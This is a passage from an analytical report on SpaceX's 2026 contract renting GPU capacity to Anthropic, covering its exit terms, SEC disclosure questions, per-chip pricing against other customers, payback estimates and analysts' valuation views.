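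Because of this freedom, SpaceX could not count on the revenue. MetaTrader's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*, a market commentary, compares the deal with the 10- to 15-year leases that Microsoft, Meta and Google sign for data centers. Those leases are long because the owner has to recover the cost of building. The commentary calls the Anthropic deal "a month-to-month rental with a notice period".

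This is a fair warning about relying on the contract, but the comparison is a bit misleading. A building and its power supply can be useful for decades, while AI chips become outdated within several years, so nobody would expect a 15-year commitment to the same chips. SpaceX had also already built the capacity it was renting out, so the contract's length affected whether it would recover its money, but not whether the site would get built.

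### What the exit gave Anthropic

Anthropic has not publicly said why it accepted a short contract. The obvious benefit was that it could stop paying for Colossus once it had cheaper capacity elsewhere. MetaTrader describes the deal as a bridge to the capacity Anthropic was building with Amazon, Google and others. If that capacity was ready early, Anthropic could leave with one quarter's notice.

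Cape Fear Advisors argues that a company with more computing capacity than it needs will give up expensive rentals first, because capacity it owns or has already paid for costs relatively little to run. Keeping Colossus costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month, and Cape Fear expected Anthropic to be able to give it up in 2027. On July 22, 2026, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD announced up to two gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027. TeraWulf was due to provide about 400 megawatts from late 2027.

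The argument holds only if Anthropic at some point has more computing capacity than it needs. If demand for Claude grew as fast as the new capacity arrived, Anthropic would want to keep its existing capacity as well.

The dates also show that the exit initially endangered Anthropic more than it helped. Under the June 1 terms, SpaceX could have taken back about 325,000 GPUs at the start of November 2026, two to eight months before the first AMD gigawatt would have arrived. Cape Fear Advisors considered Anthropic "captive" for 2026, meaning that it could not get that much capacity elsewhere. A customer in that position gains little from an exit, and its supplier can use the same exit to pressure it. This fits Musk's claim that SpaceX asked for the short term, although only SpaceX's side of that negotiation is public.

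Musk promised a "reasonable off-ramp," which would have helped Anthropic, but SpaceX disclosed no such term beyond the 90 days. Three months is a short time to replace more than 300 megawatts when computing power is scarce.

### Would either company have left early?

Some people thought an early exit was unlikely whatever the contract allowed. Before SpaceX disclosed any terms, Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research told Fortune that Musk would not want "multiple billions of dollars of GPUs sitting idle". If Grok could not keep the chips busy, SpaceX would lose $1.25 billion a month by taking them back. Anthropic was short of capacity and could not have quickly replaced what it gave up.

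Johnsen said in August that SpaceX expected the shortage to continue and was getting better terms with each new contract, Constellation Research reported. He also claimed that new spending on computing was paying for itself in less than a year. If he is right, a supplier can accept short contracts with little risk, which answers part of MetaTrader's objection.

But scarcity protected SpaceX more than Anthropic. It made Anthropic very unlikely to leave, and SpaceX could find another tenant if Anthropic did. SpaceX's revenue from the chips was therefore safer than the binding minimum suggests, even if its revenue from Anthropic was not. Scarcity made the exit more dangerous for Anthropic, because a shortage was when Musk had said he might want the chips back and when SpaceX could most easily find someone to pay more for them.

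Neither company ended the contract when it first could. By late October they had agreed on a larger deal with longer initial periods, and the earliest date for giving notice had moved to January 2027.

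## Why did SpaceX not publish the contract itself?

SpaceX described the Anthropic contract in its S-1 but did not attach it. SEC staff asked about this two weeks before the shares went on sale, and SpaceX replied that the contract was made in the ordinary course of business and that it did not depend on Anthropic's payments. SEC rules give that answer some support.

### When a company must file a contract

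A company attaches documents such as its charter and its main contracts to an S-1 as exhibits. Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, determines which contracts it must attach. The text is in the SEC's *Subpart 229.600 — Exhibits*. A company has to file any material contract made outside the ordinary course of its business, if some of the work under it still lies ahead. It can leave out a contract of the sort that "ordinarily accompanies the kind of business" it conducts, with four exceptions. Unless it is immaterial, even an ordinary contract needs filing if:

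- the other party is a director, an officer, an underwriter or certain other insiders;
- the company's business is "substantially dependent" on the contract;
- the company is buying or selling property, plant or equipment for more than 15% of the value of its fixed assets;
- it is a material lease under which the company holds property that the filing describes.

Only the exception for dependence plausibly applies. The exception for leases covers property that a company rents from someone else. Musk called the deal a lease, but SpaceX was the landlord. The exception for equipment sales doesn't apply either, because SpaceX didn't sell Anthropic any equipment.

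The rule sets no percentage for substantial dependence. One of its examples is "continuing contracts to sell the major part of registrant's products or services", where the registrant is the company that files. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) has the same wording, so SpaceX was not relying on a recently loosened rule.

SpaceX could have filed the contract without publishing every term. A company may black out terms that are immaterial and that it normally keeps private, though it must show SEC staff the full text if they ask.

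### What the SEC asked and how SpaceX answered

SEC staff review a draft S-1 by sending the company letters with numbered comments. They keep the letters confidential until at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect. The SEC released SpaceX's letters on July 13, 2026, a month after the listing. In *Post-mortem*, Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026) count four rounds of comments. The first letter, dated April 24, had 56 comments. In a Deloitte sample of 50 recent offerings, the average was 22 and none had more than 45.

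In a letter on Friday, May 29, SEC staff asked SpaceX about the contract: "Please tell us what consideration you gave to filing this agreement." They cited Item 601(b)(10) but did not accuse SpaceX of breaking it. Cape Fear Advisors quotes the question in full and gives the letter's accession number in EDGAR, the SEC's public database (0000000000-26-005505).

In the letter, SEC staff also list the $1.25 billion monthly fee among the revisions SpaceX had made "in response to prior comment 3". So SpaceX apparently disclosed the fee, the best-known fact about the contract, at least partly because the SEC had asked for more information.

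SpaceX's lawyers replied on Monday, June 1, according to Cape Fear Advisors. They wrote that the agreements were ordinary business and that none of the four exceptions applied. They gave two reasons why SpaceX did not substantially depend on the agreements. First, if the agreements ended, SpaceX could use the capacity for its own models, or it "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because computing power for the most advanced AI was scarce. Second, they argued that a right to leave on 90 days' notice was "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

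On the same day, SpaceX filed Amendment No. 1, which added the initial three-month period to its description of the exit terms. The SEC's question may have prompted that change, since the lawyers presumably reread the contract that weekend to write their answer. The confusion over Musk's posts is another possible reason. The timing was a little awkward for SpaceX because it was stressing to the SEC how easily either party could leave while telling investors that neither could leave quite as soon as the May filing had suggested.

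Nothing public indicates that the SEC pursued the question further. Cape Fear Advisors' account of the exchange ends with the June 1 answer, and SpaceX went public eleven days later without filing the contract. SEC staff may have found the answer persuasive or thought the point too minor to pursue. Investors who bought shares in June could not have read either letter.

### Was SpaceX dependent on Anthropic?

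In its July newsletter, Cape Fear Advisors rejected SpaceX's answer. It compared the $15 billion a year from Anthropic with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion and concluded that SpaceX relies on the contract, however the filing labels it.

Comparing the new fee with SpaceX's old revenue overstates Anthropic's share, because the fee adds to that revenue. The fee equals 80% of the old revenue, but if nothing else had changed, Anthropic would have supplied $15 billion out of $33.7 billion, or about 45%. Adding the $11 billion a year that Google agreed to pay from October lowers the share to about a third, close to the 34.5% of third-quarter revenue that SpaceX later attributed to the customer Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. A third is not "the major part" of revenue, though the rule gives that phrase as an example, not as a minimum.

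The rule concerns the business of the registrant, which is the whole company, including rockets and satellites. The result looks different for SpaceX's AI segment alone, which had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, because Anthropic's fee would be nearly five times that amount.

SpaceX's better argument is that a company can sell even a large share of its output to one buyer without depending on that buyer, as long as others would take the output at a similar price. An oil producer with a single refinery as its customer is in little danger if ten more refineries are bidding for its oil. If computing power was as scarce as SpaceX said, then after losing Anthropic it would have lost some weeks of rent and had to find new customers.

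There was good evidence for the shortage. On June 5, four days after the lawyers' letter, SpaceX disclosed its contract with Google. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) notes that this was SpaceX's second such deal with an AI competitor within weeks. The talks were presumably well advanced when the lawyers wrote, so the lawyers had a concrete reason to believe there were other customers. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX also warned in its S-1 that it needed many more AI chips than it could get.

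But replacing Anthropic may not have been easy. Google's contract covers about 110,000 GPUs, a third of what Anthropic rented, so SpaceX would have needed roughly three more customers of that size. Google was probably also renting different hardware. Cape Fear Advisors argues that SpaceX had not yet installed Google's chips, given the September delivery deadline and the later start of the full fee. If so, the deal shows demand for new chips and is weaker evidence of demand for the older, mixed hardware at Colossus 1. SpaceX also suggested using the capacity for Grok, but that would not have brought in $15 billion a year unless Grok found many more paying users.

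It is harder to judge whether the 90-day exit shows that SpaceX doesn't depend on Anthropic. If a short notice period were enough to show this, a company whose only customer could leave at three months' notice would count as independent of that customer, even though it would be in more danger than a company whose customer had signed for ten years. SpaceX's own right to leave suggests that it thought it could manage without Anthropic, but Anthropic's right to leave does not.

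But the test under the rule is whether the business depends on the *contract*. SpaceX could argue that it relied heavily on Anthropic's demand without relying much on the contract, which secured only a few months of fees at a time. Any fees after that depended on Anthropic still wanting the chips. That seems a fair reading of the text, though it wouldn't reassure shareholders much.

Both of SpaceX's arguments are also strongest when computing power is scarce. If it became plentiful before 2029, Anthropic would have more reason to leave the contract, and SpaceX would find it harder to replace the revenue. The lawyers based their answer on conditions in June 2026, when this was not yet a problem.

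### Can a contract be both prominent and ordinary?

Cape Fear Advisors' second objection is about consistency. SpaceX put the contract near the front of its prospectus, with a price and an end date, and the press repeated both. The newsletter argues that a filing cannot make a contract "central enough to sell an offering and ordinary enough to change without notice".

A contract can legally be both material and made in the ordinary course of business. Materiality determines whether the company must tell investors about the contract, while being ordinary mostly determines whether it must attach the text. The SEC wrote the exemption for ordinary contracts to cover material ones, since immaterial contracts never needed filing. SpaceX could therefore feature the contract prominently and leave out the document without contradicting itself.

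SpaceX's claim that the contract was ordinary business deserves more scrutiny than its claim about dependence. An ordinary contract is one that usually goes with the kind of business the company conducts, and in May 2026 SpaceX had barely begun to rent out computing power on this scale, with Cursor as its only customer before Anthropic. SpaceX did present the rentals as part of its AI business, describing in an S-1 passage quoted by Willison (2026) how it uses its computers for Grok "while also providing access to select compute capacity to third-party customers". A contract like Anthropic's would clearly be routine for an established cloud company, but it was nearly SpaceX's first, and the rule does not specify how long a company must have been in a business before its contracts count as ordinary.

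The strongest reason to publish the contract is the confusion in May over how soon either company could end it. If SpaceX had attached even a redacted copy, investors could have read the notice clause, and the argument over Musk's "180 day lease" would probably have ended quickly. That confusion supports a stricter rule, but it does not show that SpaceX broke the existing one.

### Is the text public anywhere?

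By treating the contract as ordinary business, SpaceX also avoided later disclosures. The SEC rule requires a company to attach a newly signed contract that meets the filing test to its next quarterly report, and to file any amendments. Listed companies must also announce important contracts, and important changes to them, on Form 8-K within four business days, but that requirement has much the same exemption for ordinary business.

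Cape Fear Advisors seems to have overlooked this exemption in July, when it wrote that "every material change to the arrangement is a filed act" and told readers to watch for an 8-K. SpaceX and Anthropic later changed the terms substantially. Of the ten 8-Ks SpaceX filed between its final prospectus and October 31, only one reported a new or amended material agreement, and it concerned SpaceX's merger with Cursor. None of SpaceX's filings in that period named Anthropic. Accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer supplies a tenth or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer.

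The public learned of the new terms from Anthropic's own S-1, filed on October 26, 2026. Anthropic did not attach the SpaceX agreements either. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits by group. They include financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease, two office leases and a credit agreement, but no contract with SpaceX.

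Anthropic may have had a harder case than SpaceX for not publishing the contract, because the exception for dependence also covers contracts to buy "the major part" of what a company needs. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic received $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, when its compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion. Anthropic does not name the supplier, but the amount is almost exactly what SpaceX received from its largest customer that quarter. If SpaceX supplied all of it, about half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense came from unpublished agreements. Anthropic could cite the same 90-day exit that SpaceX did. The SEC's letters to Anthropic, once released, may show whether SEC staff asked it to make that argument.

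Publication might not have revealed much about prices. Rijo found large parts of Anthropic's commercial exhibits blacked out, including what it pays for each group of chips. The missing legal terms matter more. SpaceX's lawyers assured the SEC that leaving carried no penalty, but readers cannot check whether Anthropic would get back any money it had paid in advance, whether SpaceX must keep every chip running until the notice period ends, or whether Musk has any right to take back the computers over harm to humanity.

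Anthropic's S-1 identifies the supplier as SpaceX.AI LLC, a separate legal entity from the company that sold shares to the public. Without the contract's text, outsiders can't tell whether the parent company has guaranteed that SpaceX.AI will deliver.

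## Was $1.25 billion a month a high price?

SpaceX disclosed Anthropic's monthly fee but not the price per chip. Computing contracts are easiest to compare by the price of one GPU for one hour, which can be calculated from the fee and the number of GPUs. The result depends heavily on the GPU count used, and price estimates from May were almost 50% higher than later ones.

### The price per GPU-hour

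An average month has 730 hours. The two published GPU counts give:

- **220,000 GPUs:** $1.25 billion ÷ 220,000 = $5,682 per GPU each month, and $5,682 ÷ 730 = $7.78 an hour.
- **325,000 GPUs:** $1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 = $3,846 per GPU each month, and $3,846 ÷ 730 = $5.27 an hour.

*Anthropic Will Pay $40 Billion to Rent 220,000 GPUs From a Rival* (Harmon, 2026) gave the $7.78 figure a week after the S-1 came out, and ActuIA (2026), an AI news site, has the same figure. Both divided the whole fee by the only chip count available before June 1, which covered Colossus 1 alone, or about two-thirds of the chips, so $5.27 is the better figure.

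That figure is still an average over very different chips. SpaceX has not disclosed the mix of older Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and newer Blackwells (GB200s), which rent for much more. Robonomics' *SpaceX* (2026), an investment newsletter's analysis of the S-1, assumes 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1, which leaves 95,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus II. That makes 200,000 older chips and 125,000 newer ones. This split is a reasonable guess, and several estimates below depend on it.

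Anthropic also pays for the capacity even when it sits idle, as ActuIA points out. If Anthropic kept the chips busy 70% of the time, each busy hour would cost about $7.50. A customer who rents by the hour can stop paying when demand drops at night, so the same hourly price is a worse deal for Anthropic.

### What the same chips rented for elsewhere

The best benchmark for the H100 is an average price from SemiAnalysis, cited by Harmon, which was $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up 40% since October 2025. Amazon's cloud charged $3.92 an hour on demand, meaning with no commitment. Harmon concluded that Anthropic was paying about twice Amazon's price and more than three times the market average.

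With the corrected count, $5.27 per chip-hour is about a third more than Amazon's on-demand price and a little over twice the SemiAnalysis average. But over a third of the chips are probably newer than Hoppers, and Harmon puts a GB200 at roughly 2.5 times the training speed of an H100. With that ratio and Robonomics' breakdown of the chips, Anthropic was renting the equivalent of 512,500 H100s at $3.34 an hour each, which is 15% below Amazon's price and 42% above the average. The ratio may be different for inference, which is what Anthropic mainly wanted the chips for.

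Rental prices for Blackwell chips are harder to establish. Robonomics found that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, listed four GB200 GPUs for $42 an hour, or $10.50 each. Robonomics also cites a price of $9.08 from a smaller provider, Spheron, for a GB200 "Superchip", which contains two GPUs. If that price covered the whole Superchip, Spheron was charging $4.54 per GPU.

At Amazon's price for the 200,000 Hoppers and CoreWeave's for the 125,000 Blackwells, Anthropic's fleet would have cost about $1.53 billion a month. SpaceX charged 18% less. But large customers rarely pay list prices. Harmon notes that the biggest cloud companies give discounts of 40% to 60% to customers who commit in advance, which would lower the bill to between $610 million and $920 million. SpaceX's fee was at least a third higher than those discounted prices, and perhaps double.

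The fairer comparison depends on how firmly Anthropic committed. Anthropic had promised about six months of payments, although ActuIA treats the contract as a 36-month commitment. A customer that promised three years of payments could expect a large discount. For a six-month commitment, a price somewhat below the on-demand rate is roughly what one would expect, even on a very large order.

List prices may also overstate what suppliers collect. A commenter on Robonomics' post asked why CoreWeave's revenue stayed below $10 billion a year per gigawatt if it could get $9 or $10 an hour for a GB200. The commenter suggested that CoreWeave had signed its long contracts earlier, when prices were lower. That probably explains much of the gap, and it would mean that customers who signed early were paying much less than Anthropic for similar hardware.

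Harmon defends the premium by arguing that Anthropic got one giant machine whose chips can all exchange data at full speed, which no cloud provider could have assembled for it. This argument is weak for Colossus 1 because the site reportedly had network trouble and Anthropic planned to use it for inference. Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a better explanation. He said large data centers take years to build, so SpaceX could charge extra to customers that needed computing power immediately.

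ActuIA also compares the deal with OpenAI's five-year, $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave, but the comparison can't be used to judge the price per chip. ActuIA calculates that Anthropic pays 6.3 times as much per year for a similar number of GPUs. That calculation uses CoreWeave's entire fleet of 250,000 GPUs across 32 data centers, and OpenAI was only one of several customers.

### The price per megawatt

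Data center operators often compare prices per megawatt of power. SpaceX did not disclose how much power Anthropic's chips draw, but the research firm Radio Free Mobile estimated it at about 400 megawatts. At that level, the fee is about $3.1 million per megawatt each month, or $37.5 million a year.

The estimate is close to what Anthropic's announcement implies. At the power per chip the announcement gave for Colossus 1, 325,000 GPUs would draw about 443 megawatts. But Blackwell chips use more power than Hoppers, so the actual draw is probably higher. Robonomics added up published power figures for each type of chip and got about 590 megawatts, which lowers the price to about $25 million per megawatt a year.

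Only the fee in these calculations comes from a filing. The power is always an estimate, and Robonomics' calculation also depends on its guess about the chips. The public evidence doesn't allow an estimate much more precise than $25 million to $38 million. Even the low end is at least two and a half times the figure the commenter attributed to CoreWeave, which was $10 million or less.

### What SpaceX's other customers pay

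SpaceX signed several more contracts in the months after the Anthropic deal, and they show what other buyers would accept from the same supplier.

| Customer | Monthly fee | GPUs | Payment period | Exit | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (June terms) | $1.25 billion | About 325,000, mixed | May 2026 to May 2029, reduced at first | 90 days' notice after the first three months | $5.27 |
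| Google | $920 million | About 110,000, type not disclosed | October 2026 to June 2029, with a reduced fee before October | 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026 | $11.46 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | GB300s, number not disclosed | July 2026 through 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months | Unknown |
| Unnamed, July 2026 | About $1.12 billion on average | Not disclosed | Six months, starting in October 2026 | Not disclosed | Unknown |
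| Unnamed, September 2026 | $1.11 billion | Not disclosed | From December 1, 2026, end not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |

Google's contract is the only other one with both a fee and a GPU count. Its price per chip is also more reliable than Anthropic's, because the fee explicitly depends on how many chips SpaceX delivers. According to a passage of the filing quoted by PYMNTS, if SpaceX delivered too few chips and did not make up the shortfall within the grace period, Google could either end the contract or keep what it had received and pay proportionally less. If SpaceX had delivered only 100,000 GPUs, the fee would have dropped to about $836 million. SpaceX has disclosed no such adjustment for Anthropic.

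Reflection AI is a young American company that develops open-source AI models. It rents GB300s, a later version of the GB200, at Colossus II, and its payments add up to about $6.3 billion (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). At Google's price per GPU-hour, its monthly fee of $150 million would pay for about 18,000 chips. Robonomics estimated that the contract covers 140 to 250 megawatts, but it seems to have divided the fee for the whole term by a yearly price per megawatt. Dividing one year's fee, $1.8 billion, by Robonomics's own prices gives only about 40 to 70 megawatts.

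Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, announced the September contract at a Goldman Sachs conference without naming the customer, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). He had mentioned the July contract, worth $6.7 billion, on the August earnings call. *SpaceX再签AI算力大单* (李, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists the July contract separately and reports that some analysts suspected the US defense department was behind it.

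Either unnamed customer could be Anthropic, which by October had agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December. If so, the table counts some of Anthropic's own payments as another buyer's. Even if both are other companies, their contracts don't help to judge the price, because the number of chips isn't available for either.

SpaceX's computing contracts have similar exit terms. 李 reports that Johnsen told the conference that nearly all of them let either side leave after some months, because SpaceX's own AI products may need the capacity. Google can first leave at the end of March 2027, after six months at the full fee, and Anthropic's original terms bound it for about six months from signing. So a much easier exit does not explain why Google was paying more per chip.

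### Do newer chips explain Google's higher price?

Google pays $6.19 more per GPU-hour than Anthropic did under the June terms, or a little over twice as much. The obvious explanation is that Google gets only new chips. SpaceX has not confirmed this, but Robonomics notes that Colossus II consists mainly of GB200s and GB300s, and SpaceX signed the contract months before it had to deliver.

If Anthropic had paid Google's price of $11.46 for its 125,000 newer Blackwell chips and the market price of $2.35 for its 200,000 older Hoppers, its average price would have been $5.85. It paid $5.27. The mix of chips would then account for $5.61 of the $6.19 gap between Google's price and Anthropic's, or about nine-tenths. If the Hoppers were worth Amazon's $3.92 instead, the mix would account for only three-quarters.

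Conversely, if Anthropic paid $2.35 for each Hopper, the rest of its fee works out to $9.94 for each Blackwell, 13% less than Google pays. If Colossus 1 had no Blackwells, and Anthropic's only ones were the about 105,000 at Colossus II, the price would be $11.38, almost the same as Google's. That is an extreme case, because SpaceXAI did list GB200s at Colossus 1, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the number of Blackwells there, which SpaceX has never published.

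Newer chips therefore probably explain most of the gap. The rest could be a discount for Anthropic's much larger order, or for taking an older site with a troubled network. Prices were also rising. SemiAnalysis reported a 40% increase over five months, which is about 7% a month, and Google signed about a month after Anthropic. Johnsen claimed in August that the economics were improving with each contract, which is consistent with rising prices, although he was speaking to shareholders.

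Google's price is also an imperfect benchmark, because Google stood to gain a little from the contract as a part-owner of SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors found in the prospectus that Google already owned shares in SpaceX and that one of its executives had been on the board since 2015. Robonomics puts the stake at about 6%. SpaceX disclosed the contract a week before its listing, when a large new customer could help the share price. This doesn't mean that Google overpaid on purpose. According to The Next Web, Google told reporters that it needed bridge capacity to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026) reports that Musk said in late November that Google wanted still more capacity. Only Musk has said this, but if it is true, Google didn't find the price excessive.

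### Could SpaceX earn its money back in a month?

The price can also be compared with SpaceX's costs. In an earlier draft of the S-1, reviewed by the financial data company PitchBook, SpaceX disclosed that it had built the first two clusters at Colossus II for $2.7 million per megawatt. It deleted the figure before publication. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* puts this at about a quarter of the industry benchmark and claims that, at this cost and with Anthropic's fee, SpaceX could recoup its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month.

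The arithmetic works for 400 megawatts. At $2.7 million per megawatt, they cost $1.08 billion, which is less than one monthly payment. The article's figure of 2.2 months for payback at double the cost doesn't quite fit, because it implies 1.1 months at the original cost, or more than one monthly payment.

A much larger problem is that the $2.7 million could not include the chips. Spread over 325,000 GPUs, $1.08 billion is about $3,300 per GPU, far below what these chips sell for. Martin Cid Magazine calculates that a year of Anthropic's payments would buy more than 400,000 H200s at list price, which implies a price of up to $37,500 each. It is not a strong source, but even a fifth of that price would be more than double $3,300. The deleted figure presumably covers the building, with its power supply and cooling. Morningstar's benchmark of around $11 million per megawatt is also far too low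 to include AI chips.

SpaceX's accounts support the same conclusion. According to figures in its May filing, its AI segment had capital expenditures of $26.5 billion from 2023 through March 2026, when its data centers had about one gigawatt of computing power. That comes to $26.5 million per megawatt, ten times the deleted figure. Robonomics cites a similar estimate of $29 million from the investment firm ARK. SpaceX's total includes some spending on sites that were not yet running, which raises the cost per megawatt, but excludes leased equipment and unpaid bills, which lowers it.

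The table shows how long Anthropic's full fee would take to cover each of these costs.

| Cost per megawatt | If Anthropic uses 400 megawatts | If Anthropic uses 590 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| $2.7 million (deleted figure, apparently without chips) | $1.1 billion, 0.9 months | $1.6 billion, 1.3 months |
| $26.5 million (SpaceX's AI capital spending) | $10.6 billion, 8.5 months | $15.6 billion, 12.5 months |
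| $29 million (ARK's estimate) | $11.6 billion, 9.3 months | $17.1 billion, 13.7 months |

Adding up the cost of the chips and buildings gives a similar answer. At $37,500 each, all 325,000 chips would have cost $12.2 billion. The buildings add $1.1 billion, for a total of $13.3 billion, which Anthropic's payments would cover in 10.6 months. Blackwells cost more than H200s, so the real total may be higher.

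With the chips included, payback takes roughly nine months to just over a year if SpaceX has no running costs. SpaceX has not said what it spends on electricity, repairs and staff for these chips. If those took a fifth of Anthropic's fee, payback would take 11 to 17 months.

That is still very fast, and it makes Johnsen's claim of payback in under a year believable. Bavto (2026) also quotes him as saying that capital was starting to resemble part of the cost of goods sold, an ordinary running expense. His payback claim was about new equipment, so Google's contract is a better test of it. Robonomics gives two figures for Google's fee, about $44 billion and about $50 billion a year per gigawatt. At ARK's cost, either would repay the spending in seven or eight months, ignoring running costs, though the newest chips may cost more per gigawatt than the ones ARK counted.

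By contrast, ActuIA argued that SpaceX had deliberately set the price too low to make a profit, citing the AI segment's loss of about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But that loss includes the costs of developing Grok and running the social network X, which are unrelated to renting out chips. It is also smaller than the $3.75 billion that Anthropic pays per quarter.

Depreciation is a better guide to the cost of the hardware, because it spreads the purchase price over the years SpaceX expects to use it. For the whole AI segment, depreciation and amortization came to $1.5 billion that quarter, or about $500 million a month, including chips that Anthropic doesn't rent. Anthropic's fee was two and a half times that, so SpaceX was almost certainly charging well above its costs.

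SpaceX could still lose money on the hardware if Anthropic ended the contract early. If Anthropic left as soon as the June terms allowed, it would have paid about $6.5 billion, which is between 38% and 61% of the cost of the chips and buildings, based on the estimates above. To recover the rest, SpaceX would need Anthropic to stay several more months or another customer to pay a similar price for aging chips.

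## What did analysts think the contract was worth to SpaceX?

If Anthropic stayed for about a year, its fee would cover the cost of the hardware it was using. People deciding whether to buy SpaceX shares also had to judge how the fee affected the whole company's finances, and how much to pay now for income that either side could end with 90 days' notice.

### SpaceX's finances before the deal

In the first quarter of 2026, the last before Anthropic began paying, SpaceX had revenue of $4.7 billion, after $18.7 billion in all of 2025. The connectivity segment, which is mostly Starlink, had an operating profit of $1.2 billion that quarter. But the AI segment lost about $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million, and the company had an operating loss of $1.9 billion, according to its June 1 filing.

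Those losses leave out most of what SpaceX was spending on data centers, because they include the depreciation on its equipment but not the full purchase price. The purchases count as capital spending, which was $7.7 billion in the AI segment that quarter, about three-quarters of the company's total.

At the full rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter.

| SpaceX's accounts | Amount | Anthropic's quarterly fee as a share of it |
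|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 80% |
| AI segment revenue, first quarter | $0.8 billion | 458% |
| AI segment operating loss, first quarter | $2.5 billion | 152% |
| AI capital spending, first quarter | $7.7 billion | 49% |
| AI capital spending, second quarter | $15.8 billion | 24% |

The fee was enough to turn the AI segment's loss into a profit of about $1.3 billion a quarter, as long as serving Anthropic added little to the segment's costs. But it could not pay for SpaceX's construction program. It would have covered half of the AI capital spending in the first quarter, and SpaceX doubled that spending in the second.

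### The case for SpaceX as a landlord

Brendan Burke, a research director at the advisory firm Futurum, gave the most enthusiastic account. Futurum's *SpaceX S-1* calls SpaceX an "AI cloud landlord" that can compete with Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave. Burke thought renting to a competitor was clever because it brought in money while xAI's own products matured. The article does not mention the 90-day exit. Futurum discloses that it has worked for many technology companies and that it used AI to help write the article.

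Morningstar said the deal earned money from dormant capacity and showed that the data centers had value whatever happened to Grok. Anthropic's models sold better than xAI's, and Anthropic still wanted xAI's computers, so demand for the computers did not depend on demand for Grok. PitchBook analyst Franco Granda also thought the fee validated SpaceX's infrastructure strategy, according to *Countdown to launch* (2026), PitchBook's live blog about the listing. Morningstar owns PitchBook, so the two opinions are not fully independent.

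Sean Cray of Moody's told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX's AI segment now had a proven path to profit even if Grok never caught up with its competitors. He also expected other companies to want the chips.

SpaceX's second-quarter results support the claim about idle chips. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) told analysts that the new cloud agreements had brought in $1.6 billion. The AI segment's total revenue and its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that leaves out depreciation, interest and taxes, each rose by about $1.7 billion from the first quarter. Adjusted EBITDA went from a loss of $0.6 billion to a profit of $1.1 billion. Nearly all the extra revenue was left after running costs, as one would expect if SpaceX already owned the chips and was getting little from them.

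The segment's operating loss, which includes depreciation, shrank by only $1.2 billion. SpaceX kept installing more chips, and their cost was starting to appear in its accounts. Renting out chips a company already owns is much more profitable than buying new ones to rent out, so the margins of that first quarter are a poor guide to margins on the later contracts.

### PitchBook's forecast for 2026

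Five days after the listing, Granda (2026) forecast in *SpaceX Update* that SpaceX's revenue would double in 2026, to $37.5 billion. He expected AI infrastructure to become the company's largest business, with revenue of $16.3 billion, followed by connectivity at $14.5 billion, space at $5 billion and X at $1.6 billion.

The two contracts that SpaceX had disclosed by then add up to about $11.8 billion for 2026, which is $4.5 billion short of $16.3 billion. Anthropic would pay $7.5 billion in six full monthly fees, plus roughly $1.5 billion for May and June. Google would pay about $2.8 billion in three full monthly fees, plus a reduced fee before October, which is not in the total because the amount was undisclosed.

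Granda did not show how he calculated the number. If both customers had paid in full from the month they signed, Anthropic would have owed $10 billion for the year and Google $6.4 billion, for a total of $16.4 billion. That total is very close to his forecast, so he may have overlooked the reduced fees and Google's October start. Or he may have included income from Grok and expected SpaceX to sign more customers.

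SpaceX's market value was about $2.5 trillion after its second day of trading. Granda attributed $1.5 trillion of this to rockets and Starlink and called the other $1 trillion an "AI premium".

To check whether that premium was reasonable, he looked at comparable companies' market values as multiples of their revenue. At the median for AI infrastructure companies, 11.4 times revenue, SpaceX's $16.3 billion in revenue would be worth $187 billion. Adjusting the multiples for growth raised that to almost $1.2 trillion, because revenue from renting out chips had grown from very little within months. Nearly all of the AI premium therefore depends on the assumption that this growth will continue.

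Granda called the premium "real but fragile" because the contracts were real but he saw a reason for each party to end them. Google was building its own data centers, Anthropic might not want to finance a competitor if Grok got better, and SpaceX might want the chips for itself. He still did not think the share price was irrational. He thought investors were betting that the shortage of computing power and the contracts would last, not that xAI would build the best models.

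### Reasons to pay less for the income

Caleb Naysmith argued that a contract either side could end within months was no basis for a $2 trillion valuation. He was writing for Barchart, a market data company whose articles are aimed at individual investors, and MetaTrader republished his commentary. He calculated that SpaceX's target valuation of $1.75 trillion would be about 70 times its 2026 revenue if the Anthropic payments continued at the full rate. Nvidia traded at about 25 times its sales and Microsoft at about 13. Without Anthropic, he wrote, SpaceX's multiple would rise significantly, but he gave no figure.

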